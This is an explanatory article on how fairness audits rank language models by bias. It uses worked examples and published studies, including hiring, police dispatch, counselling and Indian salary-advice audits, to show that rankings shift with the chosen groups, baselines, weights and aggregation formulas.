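# Why the ranking of language models by bias depends on the demographic groups and the baseline chosen, and how to report comparisons that hold up

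## How a fairness audit turns answers into a ranking of models

A fairness audit tests whether a language model's outputs change when only the demographic group in the input changes. The auditor picks a task, such as deciding which job applicants to interview, and writes inputs that differ only in the applicant's apparent race, sex, age or religion. Auditors often run the same test on many models, reduce each model's results to a single number, and list the models from most to least biased.

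Rankings of models by bias matter mostly to people choosing between models. The European Union's AI Act treats recruitment software as high-risk and requires bias assessment, and New York City requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. Those rules concern one system at a time, but buyers increasingly ask which model scores best on a fairness benchmark, according to *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026). Public leaderboards meet the same demand. The *LLM Leaderboard* from LIST, a research institute in Luxembourg, assesses widely used models for racism, ageism, xenophobia and several other kinds of bias, with up to 130 prompts for some of them. In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) gave each of eight models a single score from 0 to 100, counting medical and recruitment tasks three times as much as general chat. They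 meant the score to guide deployment decisions.

### From fictitious résumés to language models

The design comes from labour economics. Researchers who compare the careers of real Black and white workers cannot see everything the employers saw, so any gap might reflect differences between the workers that are missing from the data. Some researchers addressed this by sending matched pairs of trained actors to job interviews, but no two actors are identical, and the actors knew the study's purpose. A correspondence experiment replaces the actors with paper applications. British researchers began using the method around 1970, though some did not fully match the applicants' skills.

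The best-known American case is Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 paper, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* They sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago, randomly assigning distinctively white names to half and distinctively Black names to the rest. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names. Because the names were assigned at random, the 3.2-point gap can be attributed to them. It is less certain what a name conveys. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names from Massachusetts birth records, asked 30 people in Chicago about each one, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the records but which many people did not identify as Black.

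Like measuring discrimination, ranking the discriminators came before language models, and so did the concern about false rankings. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters ran a much larger experiment, with over 83,000 applications for 11,000 entry-level openings at more than 100 large firms, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024). *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2024) then graded 97 of the employers with a method that weighs how informative the grades are against how often they would put firms in the wrong order.

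An auditor can submit the same résumé to a language model under every name, because a model that receives each application in a separate session has no memory of the previous one. The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan had to send each employer different résumés and rely on random assignment, since an employer would have noticed the same résumé arriving four times under four names. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) accordingly defines the correspondence audit to include larger matrices of equivalent résumés as well as pairs. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) wrote twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and kept the work history, education and skills the same in all twelve.

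### Which sense of bias

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) argues that fairness research often confuses two meanings of "discriminate", telling groups apart and treating them unjustly. Bias here means a difference in treatment where the group should not matter, whichever group it favours. A model that favours Black applicants over otherwise identical white ones is biased, and so is one that does the reverse. *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah, 2021) places this idea under counterfactual fairness, which requires the same result for two versions of one individual who differ only in group. It contrasts this with group fairness, which requires some statistic, such as the share of applicants accepted, to be equal across groups made up of different people.

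Whether a person's demographic group should affect a model's answer depends on the task. Wang and colleagues note that the American military draft applies to men and not to women, and that an employer that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. A model that ignored sex and religion would get both cases wrong but would still do well on most existing tests, because 32 of the 37 fairness benchmarks for language models that Wang and colleagues reviewed assume that equal treatment is correct. That assumption is fairly safe when screening equally qualified people for an ordinary job, though supporters of affirmative action might dispute it even there. Whichever assumption an auditor makes is a value judgement, and the auditor ought to state it.

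### One audit from résumé to rank

Suppose a firm wants to compare two models, A and B, for screening applicants for a warehouse supervisor job (the figures here are invented). The auditor starts with 200 résumés that contain no name, pronoun or other sign of who the applicant is. The auditor then makes four versions of each résumé by adding a name that suggests a white man, a white woman, a Black man or a Black woman. The name is the group cue, the part of the input that signals a group. The four versions form a matched set, meaning they are identical except for the group cue. The auditor also keeps the version without a name.

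Names are the usual cue, but they convey little. Keita and colleagues combined names with pronouns, affiliations and gendered descriptions such as "empathetic" and "decisive", which is closer to a real résumé but makes it harder to tell which cue affected the model's answer. They also checked whether models recognised the intended group. Four models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time, but the Native American versions in 48% of answers and the white versions in only 8%, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. A cue intended as white may therefore be close to no cue. Other auditors state the group outright. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested emergency call handling by having the caller describe the suspect as a Black man in one version and give no racial description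 in the other.

Next the auditor collects the model's outputs. In this example, the model answers yes or no to whether to interview the applicant, but it could instead give a score or rank several candidates. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) used all three forms on the same hiring, lending and medical profiles. The auditor then takes the mean for each group, which for yes-or-no answers is the share of applicants selected.

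| | No name | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 50% | 54% | 52% | 56% |
| Model B | 50% | 46% | 47% | 45% | 46% |

A group's mean is hard to interpret on its own, so the auditor compares it with the mean for another condition, called the baseline. The baseline can be neutral, meaning the same input with no group cue (here the "No name" column), or it can be a named reference group, such as white men. The contrast is the group's mean minus the baseline's, with its sign kept. For Black women, the contrast with the neutral baseline is +6 points under model A and −4 under model B, while the contrast with white men is +6 under model A and 0 under model B.

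To rank the models, the auditor has to combine each model's contrasts into one bias score. One option is to average the contrasts after dropping their signs. Against the neutral baseline, this gives (0 + 4 + 2 + 6) / 4 = 3 points for model A and (4 + 3 + 5 + 4) / 4 = 4 points for model B, so B ranks as more biased. Another option is the range, the highest group result minus the lowest. It is 6 points for A and 2 for B, so A ranks as more biased. A third option uses the impact ratio, which *The Rules of the City of New York* defines as a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. The lowest impact ratio is 50/56, or 0.89, for A and 45/47, or 0.96, for B. A lower ratio means a larger disparity, so A again ranks as more biased.

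All of these calculations are correct. Model B selects fewer applicants when they are named but treats the four named groups nearly alike, while Model A treats the named groups differently. A firm whose applicants all give their names will probably care more about Model A's fault, but a single score does not show which fault it reflects. Czarnowska and colleagues observe that combining results across groups gives a concise signal but loses information.

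*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied the same steps to fourteen models. The study took about 6,000 real job postings and built four pairs of candidate profiles for each. The profiles in a pair were identical except that one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black name. Each model was told to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no, and judged 24,024 pairs. The contrast was the yes rate for white names minus the yes rate for Black names. It ranged from +2.12 percentage points for GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) to −3.01 for Llama-3.1-8B (2024). These two models are at opposite ends of a ranking by signed contrast, but a ranking by absolute size makes Llama-3.1-8B the most biased of the fourteen and GPT-3.5-turbo the second most biased.

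### Why a ranking is more fragile than a finding about one model

To show that model A favours Black women over white men, the auditor needs one contrast that is clearly different from zero. Ranking A as more biased than some model C takes a difference between two contrasts, and each contrast is already a difference:

(A's rate for Black women − A's rate for white men) − (C's rate for Black women − C's rate for white men)

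All four rates carry sampling error. Suppose A's contrast is 6 points and C's is 4, each with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 1.5 points. Both contrasts are more than two and a half standard errors from zero, so each model shows a bias on its own. The gap between them is 2 points, and if the two errors are independent, its standard error is 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points, so the auditor can't tell from these data which model is more biased. To establish the 2-point gap as firmly as the 6-point contrast, the auditor would need eighteen times as many résumés. The gap is a third the size of the contrast, which requires nine times as many because precision grows only with the square root of the sample size. That number doubles because the gap combines two errors instead of one. Giving both models the same résumés helps if chance features of those résumés push both contrasts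 the same way, but it rarely removes the problem.

Even a large audit can fail to separate models with similar scores. In the study by Gao and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.70, 0.67 and 0.61 points. Gemma gave the two members of a pair different answers in 547 of the 24,024 pairs, which implies a standard error of roughly 0.1 point. Its bias is well established, at nearly seven standard errors from zero, but its score is less than one standard error from each of the other two, so its rank between them could easily be due to chance. Scores are often this close. On *FairFund-Bench* (2026), a test of how models divide money among claimants, fourteen models had demographic bias scores between 0.03 and 0.08, and seven of them shared the lowest score. All were well below 0.20, the conventional threshold for a small effect.

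The strongest evidence that audit tools can detect bias without agreeing on how to rank models comes from Guey and colleagues, who used ten tools to measure gender bias about occupations in the same ten models. Eight tools found bias clearly above zero, but they did not agree on the order of the models. Their agreement was 0.07 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), below the average of 0.12 for random orderings. With only nine models scored by every tool, the test could have missed weak agreement, though not strong agreement. Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025), in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, had also found that widely used methods rank the same models differently. The tools in both studies differ in many ways at once, so the results do not show how much a ranking changes when an auditor keeps the task and changes one decision.

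### Five choices that can reorder the models

The warehouse example showed two of those decisions, the auditor's choice of groups and choice of baseline. Leaving out Black women cuts model A's range from 6 points to 4, and adding Asian or older applicants might reveal a gap in either model that the original four groups miss. Changing the baseline from the unnamed résumé to white men left model A's contrasts unchanged but shrank all of model B's from between 3 and 5 points to at most 1 point in either direction.

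Wording and order are less visible influences on the result. Adding a name changes the text as well as the apparent group, and a model's answer may change with any edit. A paraphrase control measures this sensitivity by rewording the prompt without changing the group, for instance by replacing "led a team of six" with "supervised six people". Order matters when one prompt lists several candidates or groups, because an item's position in the prompt can change the result, which is called a position effect. If Black women always come first, the auditor cannot separate the effect of the group from the effect of the position.

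The fifth choice is how much data to collect and how to account for noise. Even a model that treated all four groups alike would rarely select exactly the same share of each. Because dropping the signs makes every chance difference positive, the model's bias score would almost always be above zero. The score expected from random variation alone is the noise floor. It depends on the number of résumés and the number of groups, so raw scores from different audits are hard to compare. The same uncertainty affects the ranking, and a rank interval gives the range of ranks a model could plausibly hold given sampling error. With only 200 résumés, models A and B might each have a rank interval of first to second, so the firm could not tell which was less biased.

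## Choosing which groups to compare

Models differ in which groups they treat differently, and by how much. One model's outputs may change a lot with signs of a person's religion and hardly at all with signs of their sex, while another's may do the reverse. To give each model a single score, an auditor has to decide which groups to test and how much weight each group gets, and either decision can determine which model ranks as more biased.

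### Eleven models as police dispatchers

The police dispatch audit by Guey and colleagues is a useful case because they published each model's ranking score and, for several models, the parts that make up that score. They wrote two versions of each of 15 emergency calls, five each for religion, gender and race. In the religion calls, one version gives a person Islamic dress or a Muslim name and the other gives no sign of religion. In the race calls, one version describes the suspect as a Black man and the other gives no sign of race. In the gender calls, the same person is a woman in one version and a man in the other.

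Eleven models rated the priority of each version from 1 (no police response needed) to 5 (immediate specialised response). Each model did this 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin Chinese, with varying greetings and sign-offs around the call, which gave 15 × 2 × 11 × 2 × 30 = 19,800 answers. The shift for a call is the difference in priority between its two versions. Guey and colleagues averaged the sizes of these shifts, ignoring direction, so a score of 0.2 means the changed detail moved the priority by a fifth of a level on average.

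| | Religion | Gender | Race | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.193 | 0.269 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.433 | 0.153 | 0.077 | 0.221 |
| UI-TARS 1.5 7B | 0.263 | 0.043 | 0.193 | 0.167 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.050 | 0.043 | 0.007 | 0.033 |

DeepSeek, Claude and UI-TARS, a small model from ByteDance, are the three most biased models overall, and Llama is the least biased. DeepSeek is the most biased overall, but Claude is more biased on religion. UI-TARS ties with DeepSeek on race and with Llama on gender, so its ranking in an audit of only one of these would depend on which one was chosen.

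Leaving out religion would change both ends of the ranking. UI-TARS would average 0.118 and replace Claude, at 0.115, as the most biased model, though the margin is too small to mean much. Llama would no longer be the least biased, because it averages 0.025 for gender and race, while Mistral Large averages about 0.016. Mistral Large scores 0.203 on religion and close to zero on everything else.

### How much each category counts

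The overall score gives each category a third of the weight. Suppose instead that religion gets a share *w* and that gender and race split the rest equally. Claude averages 0.115 on gender and race, and DeepSeek averages 0.220, so their scores are:

Claude: 0.433*w* + 0.115(1 − *w*)

DeepSeek: 0.367*w* + 0.220(1 − *w*)

The two are equal when 0.066*w* = 0.105(1 − *w*), so *w* = 0.105 / 0.171, or about 61%. If religion's weight is higher than that, Claude ranks as the most biased model. The threshold is nearly twice religion's current weight, but a police force with a history of complaints from Muslim residents could justify going above it.

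Other comparisons don't depend on the weights. Llama scores lower than Claude and DeepSeek in every category, so it can't rank as more biased than either under any weighting. Weights matter only when each model is worse than the other in some category, and checking for this first can avoid a needless argument about what the weights should be.

Equal weights are also a value judgement, since they treat a shift of a given size as equally bad whichever group it affects. Mekky and colleagues call the weights in *HALF* value judgements that users should adjust. Those weights apply to areas of use rather than groups, but the arithmetic is the same.

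They also report that the weights reorder the models substantially, with GPT-4.1 falling from second place. But the scores in their unweighted column match those for a single dataset, not a plain average of all twelve. That average gives almost the same order as the weighted score, so the moderate weights made little difference. Only two pairs of neighbours swap places, o4-mini with GPT-4.1-mini and the 8-billion-parameter Llama with the 1-billion one.

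### What a category score contains

Claude's high score on religion comes mostly from one call, about a man with a backpack who has been standing near a monument for half an hour. When the call included a sign that he was Muslim, Claude lowered the priority by 1.667 levels in English and 2.000 in Mandarin. Those two shifts make up about 85% of Claude's total for religion. Without that call, its score would be 0.083 instead of 0.433.

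The direction of a shift also matters, but the score ignores the sign, so shifts in either direction add to it. In this call, Claude treated Muslims as less dangerous, though someone who reads that it is the more biased of the two on religion would probably assume the opposite. In another call, about a bag abandoned in a subway station, nine of the eleven models raised the priority in English when the man appeared to be Muslim.

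The categories are also narrower than their names. "Religion" covers only signs that someone is Muslim, and "race" covers only the description of a suspect as a Black man. A model that reacted strongly to Jewish or Latino suspects could score zero on both. The categories also use different baselines. Religion and race are compared with a neutral version of the call, but gender is compared with the male version. A model that raised the priority equally for women and men, relative to a person of unstated sex, would therefore score zero on gender, while the same reaction to a sign of religion would count in full. The overall score mixes both kinds of comparison.

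Language changes the category scores without much effect on the total:

| Mean shift, all eleven models | Religion | Gender | Race | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.210 | 0.079 | 0.109 | 0.133 |
| Mandarin Chinese | 0.176 | 0.154 | 0.055 | 0.128 |

Gender bias is about twice as large in Mandarin as in English and race bias about half as large, so the changes nearly cancel in the total. Gender and race swap places in the order of categories, according to Guey and colleagues' own figures, although they write that the order is the same in both languages. The choice of language therefore changes how much each category contributes to the total, even though the nominal weights are equal. Gender supplies about 20% of the summed category scores in English and 40% in Mandarin.

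The model that ranks as most biased can change with the language too. In *RupeeBias*, Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for advice on pay and prices on behalf of Indian technology workers. They wrote every question in both English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English common online, and measured the percentage gap between the answers for two otherwise identical people. In English, the Indian model Sarvam 105B had the largest average gap, at 39.8%. In Hinglish, DeepSeek V3.2 had the largest, at 38.7%, compared with 36.0% for Sarvam.

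### Evidence from other audits

A model might seem to have different biases for different groups only because the auditor tested each group differently. Berrayana and colleagues reduced this problem by applying the same three methods to nationality and gender, using the same 31 nationalities each time. In one method, five models answered about 350 leading questions per category, such as why women tend to be too dramatic, and a language model graded the answers for bias. Llama-3.1-8B did better than the five-model average on nationality and worse than average on gender. On nationality, it came second with this method but last on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotyped assumptions. The leading questions still had to differ between the categories, only five models were tested, and one of them, Llama-3.1-70B, was also the grader.

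*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) found similar differences among seven models. Straattaal is a Dutch street language with many words from Surinamese, Moroccan and Caribbean languages. The models rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they associated Straattaal and standard Dutch with various kinds of people. GPT-5.1 had the second-strongest stereotype about ethnicity, with a 50-point gap between the two varieties, but the fifth-strongest about gender, with a 9-point gap. Llama 4 Maverick was fifth on ethnicity and first on gender. These results are weaker evidence about how a model would treat job applicants, because the models rated associations with a way of speaking rather than making decisions about people.

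An auditor must also decide whether to combine attributes, for instance by testing Black women as well as women and Black people. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) added a second attribute to existing test items about one attribute, for example changing "a man and a woman" to "an Asian man and an Asian woman". In one task, ten models continued a text and GPT-5.2 scored the result for bias. On items about gender, Gemini 3 Flash scored as more biased than Llama-3.1-8B when the people were white (28.8 against 24.3) but less biased when they were Black (16.8 against 20.1).

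That was the only difference between the two rankings of ten models, though, and when human raters scored a sample of the texts, the order was exactly the same for white and Black people. The order changed more in a second task, recognising biased statements, where Llama-3.3-70B came seventh when the added word was "white" and last when it was "Black". Changing the group can reorder the models, but an auditor shouldn't assume that it will.

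### How averaging dilutes a large effect

Adding groups to a comparison can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose one model selects Black women for interview 12 percentage points less often than unnamed applicants, and selects white men, white women and Black men at the same rate as unnamed applicants. The average size of its gaps over the four groups is 3 points. A second model selects all four groups 2 points less often than unnamed applicants, so its average is 2 and it ranks as less biased. The auditor then adds eight groups, which the first model selects at the same rate as unnamed applicants and the second selects 2 points less often. The first model's average falls to 12 / 12 = 1 point and the second's stays at 2, so the first now ranks as less biased, even though it still selects Black women 12 points less often.

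In the dispatch audit, Mistral Large ranks as the second least biased of the eleven models overall, even though its religion score of 0.203 is slightly above the average of 0.193. Its responses barely change with gender or race, which dilutes the effect of religion on its overall score.

Dilution is harder to notice when the categories contain different numbers of groups. *RupeeBias* covers 87 groups in six categories. Nair and colleagues compare every group with every other group in its category and then average over all the pairs. A category with *n* groups has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so its share of the overall score grows roughly with the square of the number of groups:

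| Category | Groups | Pairs | Share of the score's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region | 30 | 435 | 51% |
| Caste | 24 | 276 | 32% |
| Religion | 12 | 66 | 8% |
| Disability | 11 | 55 | 6% |
| Gender | 5 | 10 | 1% |
| Urban or rural home | 5 | 10 | 1% |

For most of the nine models, the largest gaps are between urban and rural people, but this comparison has only about 1% of the weight in the overall gap. Region has about half the weight because the list of regional identities is long. Claude Haiku 4.5 has the second-lowest overall gap but the widest separation between six prominent Indian religions, favouring Jains over Muslims, Christians and Sikhs. Nair and colleagues report each category separately and advise against reducing bias to a single ranking.

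Averaging within each category first and then across the categories would give all six equal weight, but it could still hide a gap that affects one group in a long list. If a model gave 23 castes the same advice and one caste different advice, only 23 of the 276 pairs would show a gap. If that gap were 24%, the average across all pairs would be only 2%. Reporting the result for the worst-treated group avoids this problem. So does reporting the range, but the range tends to grow with the number of groups even when a model treats them all alike, as *AgentFairBench* (2026) points out.

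Averaging individual answers can also hide extreme bias. Berrayana and colleagues note that a model whose answers are extremely biased half the time and perfectly fair the other half has the same mean as one whose answers are all moderately biased. They measured the share of biased answers instead.

### Names, labels and other cues

Different cues for the same group can also give different results. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice. They signalled the user's race through a first name, an explicit label, an earlier conversation or African American English. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, the race the model favoured clearly reversed between at least two cues. An auditor who used only one cue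 would have found a different direction of bias from the majority of cues in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender. These percentages measure disagreement between cues rather than error, because the majority may be wrong.

This is partly because some cues are much clearer than others. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified Black users 99% of the time from an explicit label, between 9% and 36% from a name, and less than 2% from an earlier conversation. Cues also carry other information. Dialect, for example, changes the grammar and vocabulary of the request, and a model may respond to those changes directly. OLMo 2, an open model, never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet its answers varied more with dialect than the other two models' answers did.

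The Straattaal study directly compares names and labels. In a second test, Oldenhof and colleagues gave the models two names, such as Mohamed and Martijn, and asked them to assign each word in a list to one of the names. The score runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means every Straattaal word went to the name that suggests a migration background and every standard Dutch word to the other. Stating the language varieties and ethnic backgrounds outright raised the score by 0.36 on average. The increase was greatest for the larger models, so the gap between two models' scores depends partly on whether the auditor uses names or labels. Labels made no difference to the scores of 40 Dutch speakers who took a version of the test, perhaps because those scores were already close to the maximum.

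*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) also found more bias when the prompt named someone as a dialect speaker than when the person wrote in dialect, but describes this as the reverse of earlier findings on explicit mentions of demographic groups. Auditors therefore can't assume that labels always raise bias scores and adjust for the increase. Tonneau and colleagues recommend the safer course of using several cues that real users would give and reporting the result for each.

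### A procedure for choosing groups

The auditor should start with the people the system will affect rather than the groups in an existing benchmark, which may have been chosen for another purpose. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) gives the example of RedditBias, a dataset that over-represents women, Black people, LGBTQ+ people and non-Christians because its makers wanted to expose hateful language. That makes sense for studying online abuse, but it is a poor guide to who applies for warehouse jobs. Nair and colleagues took their disability groups from India's disability rights law and their urban and rural groups from official classifications. The warehouse firm could use employment law, local workforce statistics and its own record of complaints. It should include small groups that have legal protection or have faced discrimination, and test in every language people apply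 in.

The auditor should then fix the weights and write down the reasons for them before looking at any results. Someone who already knows that Claude overtakes DeepSeek at a weight of 61% can set the weight to make either model win. The auditor should choose the number of groups in each category with the same care, since listing many groups in one category can give it more weight than anyone intended. If the people commissioning the audit can't agree on weights, the auditor can report the weight at which the ranking changes and let them judge whether their own would be above or below it.

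Whatever weights a report uses, it should give the results for each category separately, with a signed contrast for every group. It can add an overall score if all the categories use the same kind of baseline. From the dispatch audit, a police force would then learn that Claude's main fault concerns religion and that, in the call with the largest effect, Claude gave a lower priority when the call was about a Muslim man.

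Finally, the auditor should list the groups left out and give the reason for each. Sometimes the reason is practical. The warehouse audit might omit age because an older applicant would normally have an earlier graduation date and a longer work history, and with those changes the résumés would no longer match. The firm would then know that model B was found to be less biased than model A only on race and sex, and that it has no evidence about how either model treats a 60-year-old.

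## Choosing the baseline each group is compared with

Auditors commonly use one of five baselines, and each answers a different question.

| Baseline | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | Whether mentioning a group changes the result at all |
| Fixed reference group | Whether the model treats other groups differently from that one |
| Most favoured group | How far each group falls short of the best-treated one |
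| Average of the groups | Which groups do better or worse than is typical |
| All pairs | How much two groups picked at random differ |

The neutral prompt needs an extra set of answers from the model, while the other four baselines reuse the results for the named groups. The most favoured group can change from one model to the next, but a fixed reference group is the same for every model. For example, DiscrimEval, a set of yes-or-no decision questions from the AI company Anthropic, uses a 60-year-old white man.

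### Three formulas behind most bias scores

Czarnowska and colleagues surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found 26 measures that compare a system's performance across groups. Three general formulas cover 22 of them. In these formulas, S₁ to Sₙ are the sets of examples about each of the *n* groups, and φ is the score for a set, such as the mean rating or the share selected. The function *d* compares scores, usually by taking their absolute difference.

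Pairwise comparison: (1/N) Σ *d*(φ(Sᵢ), φ(Sⱼ)), summed over every pair of groups

Background comparison: (1/N) Σ *d*(φ(Bᵢ), φ(Sᵢ)), summed over every group

Multi-group comparison: *d*(φ(S₁), φ(S₂), …, φ(Sₙ))

The pairwise formula gives the average difference between two randomly chosen groups. In the background formula, Bᵢ is whatever the auditor compares group *i* with, which can be the neutral prompt, a reference group, the most favoured group or the average. The multi-group formula uses all the scores at once, and *d* is usually their range or standard deviation.

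N turns the sum into an average, so it should equal the number of terms in the sum. Czarnowska and colleagues found that in some influential measures it doesn't. Two of them add up the differences without dividing, so their scores rise with every group added. Another adds up the differences over all pairs but divides by the number of groups. Since *n* groups make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, its result is (*n* − 1)/2 times the average. That factor is 1 for the three age groups in their experiments but 6 for the 13 disability groups, so disability would look six times as biased as age even if the average gap were the same.

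This mistake multiplies the scores of all models tested on the same list of groups by the same number, so it doesn't change their ranking. The ranking can change if the scores come from audits with different lists, or if one model refuses to answer about some groups and the auditor leaves those groups out.

Each formula also has a version for matched sets, in which the auditor compares the scores within each set and then averages over the sets. Suppose a model scores the Black version of a résumé 5 points above the white version for half the résumés and 5 points below it for the rest. The group means are equal, so comparing them gives 0, while the matched version gives 5. Comparing means, as in the warehouse example, detects only bias that favors the same group in most cases.

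### Three models, each the most biased once

Three invented models, A, B and C (not the two in the warehouse example), score the same applications from 0 to 100. Each application appears once with no group cue and once for each of three groups, with these mean scores:

| | Neutral | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Model B | 70 | 72 | 69 | 70 |
| Model C | 70 | 70 | 70 | 66 |

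Against the neutral prompt, A's contrasts are −6, −6 and −6, B's are +2, −1 and 0, and C's are 0, 0 and −4. The averages of their absolute values are 6 for A, 1 for B and 1.33 for C, so the order from most to least biased is A, C, B.

With white applicants as the reference group, each model has two contrasts: 0 and 0 for A, −3 and −2 for B, and 0 and −4 for C. Their average sizes are 0, 2.5 and 2, so the order from largest to smallest is now B, C, A. The range is 0 for A, 3 for B and 4 for C, which gives a third order: C, B, A.

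The other baselines add to the disagreement:

| Bias score | A | B | C | Most biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute contrast with neutral | 6 | 1 | 1.33 | A |
| With white applicants | 0 | 2.5 | 2 | B |
| With Black applicants | 0 | 2 | 2 | B and C |
| With Hispanic applicants | 0 | 1.5 | 4 | C |
| With the most favoured group | 0 | 2.5 | 2 | B |
| With the average of the groups | 0 | 1.11 | 1.78 | C |
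| Mean difference over all pairs | 0 | 2 | 2.67 | C |
| Range | 0 | 3 | 4 | C |

Model A is the worst of the three against the neutral prompt but shows no bias on any other score. The order of B and C depends on which group is the reference. Model C treats only Hispanic applicants differently, so both of its contrasts are 4 points when they are the reference group. When white applicants are the reference, one contrast is 4 points and the other is 0. Model B gets its highest score with white applicants as the reference, because they are the group furthest from the rest. A model looks worse when the reference group is the one it treats unlike the others.

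### Why signed contrasts convert and averages don't

An auditor can convert a signed contrast from one baseline to another by subtraction:

contrast with white applicants = contrast with neutral − white applicants' own contrast with neutral

For Black applicants under model B, this gives −1 − 2 = −3, which matches 69 − 72. So if an auditor publishes every group's signed contrast with the neutral prompt, readers can work out the contrasts for all the other baselines.

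Averages of absolute contrasts can't be converted from one baseline to another. Suppose two models each have a mean absolute contrast of 2 points with the neutral prompt across two groups. The first model's contrasts are −2 and −2, so it treats the groups alike. The second model's are +2 and −2, so its groups are 4 points apart. A reader who sees only the averages can't tell the two models apart.

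A model whose contrasts with the neutral prompt are all close to zero must also treat the groups nearly alike, because the gap between two groups can't exceed the sum of the sizes of their contrasts. The reverse doesn't hold, as model A shows. The ranking of models can also differ between the two measures, since model B has the smallest contrasts with the neutral prompt but not the smallest gaps between groups.

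### Splitting the score into two parts

Squaring the contrasts instead of dropping their signs makes it possible to separate a model's reaction to any group cue from its different treatment of particular groups. Let *c* be a group's contrast with the neutral prompt and *m* the mean of the contrasts over all the groups. Each contrast is the mean plus the group's own deviation from it, so

*c*² = (*m* + (*c* − *m*))² = *m*² + 2*m*(*c* − *m*) + (*c* − *m*)²

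Now average over the groups. The deviations add up to zero, so the middle term disappears:

mean of *c*² = *m*² + mean of (*c* − *m*)²

The first term on the right is the squared effect of mentioning any group. The second is the variance between the groups. It doesn't depend on the neutral prompt, because subtracting the same neutral score from every group leaves the differences between them unchanged.

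| | Mean squared contrast | Squared effect of mentioning any group | Variance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 36.00 | 36.00 | 0.00 |
| Model B | 1.67 | 0.11 | 1.56 |
| Model C | 5.33 | 1.78 | 3.56 |

The last two columns in each row add up to the first, apart from rounding. All of model A's score comes from the effect of mentioning any group at all, while most of B's and C's scores comes from differences between groups.

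For any baseline, the mean squared contrast equals the squared distance between the baseline and the average of the groups, plus the variance across groups. Changing the baseline changes only the squared distance, which is zero when the baseline is the average of the groups. The mean squared difference over all pairs of groups is the variance multiplied by 2*n*/(*n* − 1), so both rank models in the same order.

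A drawback of squaring is that one large gap counts for more than several small ones. With white applicants as the reference, averaging the squares over all three groups gives 4.33 for B and 5.33 for C, which reverses their order in the table of absolute values. The split is more useful for reporting two numbers per model than for producing a better single number.

Which of the two numbers matters depends on whom the system will compare. If every applicant gives a name and the firm interviews the ten highest scorers, model A's 6-point penalty lowers every score equally and doesn't change who gets an interview. If the firm interviews everyone who scores at least 65, model A may reject applicants who would have passed without a name. If only some applicants reveal their background, only they lose points.

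### A counselling audit that used a neutral baseline

*Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested six models acting as school counsellors. The models gave 243,000 answers to multiple-choice questions about a student's prospects, effort or behaviour, and the researchers scored each answer from 1 to 4. The baseline version of each case referred to "a student", with no group label. The other versions used 14 labels: eight combinations of race and gender, four levels of family wealth and two immigrant backgrounds.

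DeepSeek Reasoner rated students of every race, including white students, more favourably than the neutral baseline, "a student". Its contrast for Hispanic boys was +0.28. Adamczyk and colleagues describe this as strong racial favouritism, which is accurate against that baseline. If white students were the baseline instead, any bonus they share with the other groups would cancel out, and DeepSeek Reasoner could look much less biased.

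GPT-5.2 was the least biased model, with no significant difference from the neutral-prompt baseline for 13 of the 14 labels. This finding is more likely to hold with other baselines, because groups whose results are all close to the neutral prompt's can't differ much from each other.

Two results pooled over the six models show that comparing each group with a neutral baseline can hide the size of the gap between groups. When the case contained only the label, the models rated low-income students' prospects after graduation 0.59 below the baseline and affluent students' 0.39 above it. When teachers described the student in vague negative terms, the models rated Asian girls' suitability for gifted programmes 0.52 above the baseline and African American boys' 0.56 above it.

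The two pairs differ from the baseline by similar average amounts, 0.49 and 0.54. But low-income and affluent students are 0.98 apart on a four-point scale, while the Asian girls and African American boys are only 0.04 apart. In the gifted-programme case, the models seem to have favoured students with any label. These effects are among the largest in the study, where only 111 of the 756 combinations of label, context and level of detail differed significantly from the baseline.

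### Whether rankings of real models reverse

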